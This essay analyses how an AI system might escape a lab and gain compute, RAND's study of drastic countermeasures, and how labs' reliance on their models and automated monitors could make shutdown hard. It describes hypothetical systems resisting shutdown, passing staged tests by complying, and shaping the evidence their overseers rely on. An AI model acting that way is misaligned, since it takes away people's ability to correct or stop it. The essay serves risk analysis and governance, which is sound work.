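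Bollinger and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and then acquire resources independently, though they thought the gap was closing rapidly.

### Chips, power and repairs

Even a system with money and allies would rely on an industry it did not control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A system could steal or rent existing chips, but it could not make new ones without help from many companies in several countries.

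Its existing chips would gradually fail. At Google DeepMind's assumed rate of one breakdown per chip per year, a copy running on 16 chips would have a breakdown about every 23 days. Restarting the machine fixes many breakdowns, but some require a person to replace a part. If 5% of chips failed permanently each year, about 60% would still work after ten years. Wear would not stop a system quickly, though its ageing chips would fall further behind new ones.

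A superintelligence's physical needs would not make it depend on the lab, because power companies and technicians would serve it like any other customer as long as it stayed hidden. Those needs would restrain it mainly if people discovered it and refused to help, or if it harmed the society that kept its machines running.

Robots could eventually remove this restraint, but they would have to repair data centres and power stations, and in the long run also run chip factories and the mines and chemical plants that supply them. The few estimates of when this might happen come largely from scenarios. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has robotics passing human ability around October 2027. Even once a robot could do a technician's job, someone would still have to build millions of them in factories that people now run. Building an industry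 takes years, while software can be copied in minutes or hours, so physical independence would probably come long after a system could run outside the lab.

### How large a share of the world's chips?

AI safety researchers disagree about how large an independent system could become. A system with 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would have about one million, nearly as many as Anthropic used. Renting that many for a year would cost $22 billion to $35 billion at the same prices.

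Those who think a system could become very large point out that its copies would give it an enormous supply of skilled labour. Owners outside the largest companies hold about 4 million H100-equivalents, and nobody has a full list of them. Some countries might have weak rules, or relax them to attract business.

Other researchers think the world could shut such a system out of most of the chip supply. Sellers and cloud providers would become more careful once they knew about the danger. The system would still have to bid against lawful companies, and every additional copy would make it easier to find. Vermeer (2025) similarly argues in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that a system that had to gather computing power from other people's devices could face defenders with whole data centres.

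The sceptics have the stronger case about the system's share of the world's AI compute. If the total stock doubled every nine months, as sales have been doing, a system that held 1% of it and could get no more would have about 0.16% two years later. It would have to keep acquiring chips at the industry's pace to maintain its 1% share.

Even a small share of the world's AI compute may be enough to do harm, since one-thousandth of it could run tens of thousands of slow agents. Some researchers who doubt that a system could ever hold 5% of that compute also doubt that governments could eliminate the system completely. They compare it to an insurgency of small, separate groups, which can survive for years against a much stronger opponent.

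The answer could also change if governments agreed to slow AI development. An independent system would ignore the agreement and might catch up with the labs. But governments able to enforce a slowdown on the labs could probably also restrict the sale and rental of chips, which would slow the independent system too. The system's existence might still make the agreement harder to reach, because each government would worry about falling behind it.

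### Last-resort responses

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, switching off one company's data centres would not be enough. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three more drastic responses in November 2025. He chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with global effect, if a system posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

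The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. This produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken it tenfold, and data centres may be built in ways that protect their machines. One detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take:

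15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. The pulses would do enormous damage to power grids and communications, which people would need to fight whatever remained of the system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

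Shutting down the internet would aim to stop copies of the system from spreading and coordinating. Governments could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. This would be difficult because the internet has no central switch. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points, along with key groups of cables, could disrupt most traffic, but a capable system might find other routes. The shutdown would also cripple banks, emergency services and industry. It would only contain the system, because copies already running would continue while people tried to find them without the internet.

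The third response is to use specialised AI against the system. One kind of program would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power. Another would find the system's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers this approach more promising and less destructive than the other two, but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat a superintelligence might itself escape human control, while a strictly limited one might lose.

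He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. An earlier RAND exercise had similar findings. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) ran four simulated meetings of senior American officials after a global cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they first needed to know who was responsible. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so widely. However, the scenario assumed that spread, so the exercise provides little evidence about how likely it is.

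Vermeer's study deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it does not show that ordinary shutdowns would fail. He thinks local measures would probably be better wherever the authorities could identify the machines involved. A Vox article on his work suggests that killing a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet, but this problem arises only when copies run on machines that nobody has identified.

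The best time to act is therefore while the system still runs at a few known sites, before anyone can be certain it is dangerous. Operators would have to accept some false alarms. Mistakenly shutting down one lab's data centres might set its customers back by days, but this would be less harmful than doing the same to the internet, which could kill people.

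## When the lab depends on its AI system

Stopping a system early, while it still runs at a few known sites, requires an operator willing to act on uncertain evidence. The argument for dependence assumes that the operator weighs this evidence independently. But a lab that relied on the system for its income, research and security might be able to stop it yet feel unable to do without it. If the lab also relied on the system for advice, it might never learn that the system should be stopped.

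### Three reasons a system might stay

Suppose a superintelligence has run on a lab's computers for a year, and its weights have never left. A *confined* system stays because it can't get its weights out or can't find enough chips elsewhere. A *deferential* system could leave, but it accepts that people have the authority to stop it. A *satisfied* system could also leave but has no reason to, because the lab already does what it wants.

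| System | What happens if the lab orders a shutdown | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Confined | It stops, whether or not it accepts the order | Stolen weights, better algorithms or a patron with chips |
| Deferential | It stops, even if the lab could not have forced it to | Retraining, or a flaw in its values that nobody had noticed |
| Satisfied | It may argue, resist or leave | The lab refuses it something important |

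Dependence on the lab's computing infrastructure restrains only the confined system. The deferential system is safe because of its values, so it would still be safe if chips were plentiful. The satisfied system may not be safe.

A year of good behaviour is consistent with all three. The lab would learn more by refusing the system something it wanted, for instance by cutting its computing power or rejecting a plan it recommended. But a lab that nearly always follows the system's advice rarely does this, and a capable system might recognise a staged refusal as a test and comply.

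A system might be satisfied for a harmless reason, such as training that gave it the same aims as the lab. Or the lab might have adopted the system's aims by accepting its recommendations one at a time. In both cases, the managers approve what the system proposes. The two cases would look different only if the managers came to want something the system opposed.

Today's models seem closest to confined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading labs could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. That conclusion is about agents acting without permission, and confinement does not limit how much a lab comes to rely on agents that have permission.

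Confinement may also be temporary, since better algorithms reduce the number of chips a system needs. A lab that relied on confinement would need the system to become deferential before it could leave.

### What labs already delegate

Several published figures show how much work the labs have handed over to their models, but none measures how much a lab could still do if its models stopped.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as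 much with Anthropic's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If the estimate were right, a team that lost its models would need about four days to do what it now does in one.

Models also do much of the research. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Leads" means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work is fully autonomous.

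OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio compares running time, not output. The agents still relied heavily on OpenAI's staff, who set the priorities and intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A lab's independence depends even more on who checks the work. At Anthropic, an automated version of Claude checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automated monitor screens each of their actions first. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50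 of these reach a person. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions have succeeded, so some of the evidence about how well its models work comes from the models themselves.

The labs report all these figures themselves, and they have reasons to exaggerate them to investors and play them down to regulators. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes access to such information as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from tests of what models can do, which may not reflect how much real work the models have taken over. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of a lab's research spending that goes to capital. It would also help to know how much research a lab completed in a month without its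 best model.

Customers rely on the models too. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A sudden shutdown would therefore interrupt a great deal of work, though heavy use doesn't prove that people couldn't manage without a model.

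### Stopping one model for a day

Suppose a hospital network, a power grid operator and the lab's own security team all use the same model. The lab's staff notice behaviour that might be an early sign of deception, and they want to stop the model for 24 hours to investigate. The costs below are invented, except where they use Anthropic's figures.

The hospitals use the model to schedule operations, read scans and check prescriptions. They carry out 1,000 planned operations on a normal day but could manage only 600 without the model, and doctors might miss some dangerous prescriptions. To stop it, the network's medical director would have to agree to postpone the other 400 operations and bring in extra staff.

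On the grid, the model predicts demand and adjusts the output of power stations. People could do this less precisely, so they would keep more spare capacity running. If they needed an extra 2,000 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, the day would cost:

2,000 megawatts × 24 hours × $50 = $2.4 million

There would also be a small chance of a blackout, which could cost far more. The grid's managers, and perhaps the energy regulator, would have to agree.

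In the lab, the model screens the actions of other agents and looks for intruders. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 32 million a day. At one decision a minute for eight hours a day, checking them by hand would take about 67,000 people. But if the agents ran on the same model as the monitor, they would stop when it did, leaving no new decisions to check. The lab would still have weaker defences against outsiders for a day, perhaps just when they most wanted to steal the weights.

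Stopping the model would also interrupt safety research. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. The lab's head of security and its chief executive would both have to accept these losses.

Technically, the lab could stop the model without the hospitals' or the grid's consent. But a stop without warning might kill patients, so the lab's managers would probably want both customers to prepare first. Each customer would ask how likely it was that the model was really dangerous. If *C* is the cost of stopping, *D* is the damage that stopping would prevent and *p* is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

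*p* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *D*

Suppose *D* is $100 billion. If the model did only office work and a day without it cost $10 million, the lab should stop it at any probability above 0.01%. If hospitals, grids and much of the economy used it and a day without it cost $5 billion, the probability would have to exceed 5% to justify stopping it. The same weak warning could therefore justify a shutdown in the first year but not in the fifth, even if the model had become no safer.

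For a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity, *D* is so large that even a low probability would justify a very costly shutdown. But the lab would bear much of the cost of a shutdown, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people, so a lab that counted only its own losses would wait too long to shut the system down.

The managers also have to estimate *p* and *C*. If the lab's investigators use the model to search the lab's records, and the hospital and the grid operator use it to predict the effects of a shutdown, all three may conclude in good faith that stopping it is unwise. Their judgments would all depend on the model itself, even though they would appear to be independent.

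### Losing influence without a break-out

Everyone in this example can still stop the model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies in much the same way, without any AI system breaking out or trying to seize power.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people for two reasons. People direct them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is directing them. The researchers think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

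In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what people wanted.

Governments might change in a similar way. They have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and equipped with automated police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil and can give less attention to the public.

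People might see this happening and still fail to stop it. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Solving one problem could also worsen another. If a government taxed AI to support the unemployed, people would have an income, but they would become more dependent on a government that had less need of them.

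People could stay well off but lose their influence over how the economy develops, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably.

The same process could happen inside a lab. Managers listen to their engineers partly because they need them, and engineers who thought a system was dangerous could refuse to restart it. Their refusal would matter less if models could do their jobs. Staff might also stop understanding the work well enough to object. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people's remarks, but they concern the kind of knowledge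 a lab would need to manage without its model.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly historical analogy. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. People could also keep an income by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning shares would preserve people's power for long, and cite the English landowners who lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

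*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because people who were losing their jobs could vote for restrictions while their votes still counted, and data centres need land, electricity and permits that governments can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the same competitive pressures discourage governments from refusing. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support both sides, since they interrupted work on AI but each ended within weeks.

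This process matters to the dependence argument if it could happen even in part. A superintelligence could need the lab for every chip it used, obey every instruction and never copy itself, while the people giving the instructions gradually lost the ability to give different ones. Kulveit and colleagues also emphasise that the problem would remain even if each AI system did what its developer intended, because the pressure comes from competition between the institutions that use these systems.

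### Making a shutdown affordable

Rival models are the most obvious remedy. If the hospitals could switch to another company's model within an hour, stopping the first would do them little harm. Hugging Face did something like this in July, when it used an open-weight model after commercial ones had refused its requests.

OpenAI's figures give some idea of how easily a lab can adjust. In the week after the company restricted its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. This implies that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much as the Astra class:

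0.85 × 59.2% ÷ 17.2% ≈ 2.9

So Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and the total barely changed when OpenAI restricted them. A lab can restrict one model and still keep its chips busy, which makes the decision easier. But the figures don't show whether the other work was as valuable. A model that did most of the lab's work would also be harder to replace.

To be able to switch to another supplier's model, a hospital would have to test it in advance, connect it to patients' records and keep it up to date. The backup should also run on a different cloud provider's machines, in case the lab's provider has to shut down everything the lab runs there. If the backup were also a superintelligence, switching to it might replace one danger with another.

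Rivals that protect the hospitals would also take the lab's customers, which makes a shutdown more expensive for the lab.

A staged shutdown could reduce the harm to everyone. The lab might first stop training the model and adding copies, then cut off customers who use it for routine work, and keep it running for the hospitals and the grid until they had switched to something else. This makes sense if the model is merely unreliable, but if the lab suspects that it is hostile, shutting it down in stages gives the model time to respond and leaves its most influential copies running longest.

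Restoring an AI system in stages may be safer than shutting it down in stages. OpenAI added restrictions when it restored the training service it had shut down in July. A lab could similarly stop a system everywhere at once, then restore it with fewer permissions, starting with the hospitals. This would give the system less warning than a staged shutdown, but it works only if the hospitals can manage without the system for the first few hours.

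For those hours they would need people who could do the work by hand, but such skills are easy to lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work. A small example comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team has stopped holding them.

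Regular practice would slow this loss. If a hospital worked without the model for one day every three months, it would give up the model's help on about 1% of days. The exercise would also let the hospital measure *C* without relying on the model. For some jobs, though, no manual substitute is realistic, because no lab is going to keep 67,000 people ready to check its agents' decisions.

A government could require such preparations by law. A hospital or grid operator might have to show that it could run for a week without a model before using it for essential work. Hospitals may not prepare enough on their own, because each considers its own risk. None is responsible for the combined effect of thousands of organisations relying on one system, and that effect could make a shutdown unthinkable.

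Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about rules that limit the use of AI, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries without the rule gain an advantage. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. A duty to keep AI systems replaceable should be easier to sustain than a ban, because a hospital, for example, could still use the best model on all but a few days of the year.

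A legal requirement to have a backup would become harder to meet as the best model pulled further ahead of the others. Nothing could fully replace a superintelligence except another one, so the backup would usually be worse. The law would have to specify how much worse the service could get, and for how long. It might, for example, require hospitals to continue all emergency surgery for a week but let them postpone routine operations. The lab would then know it had a week to investigate before the shutdown itself began to cause deaths.
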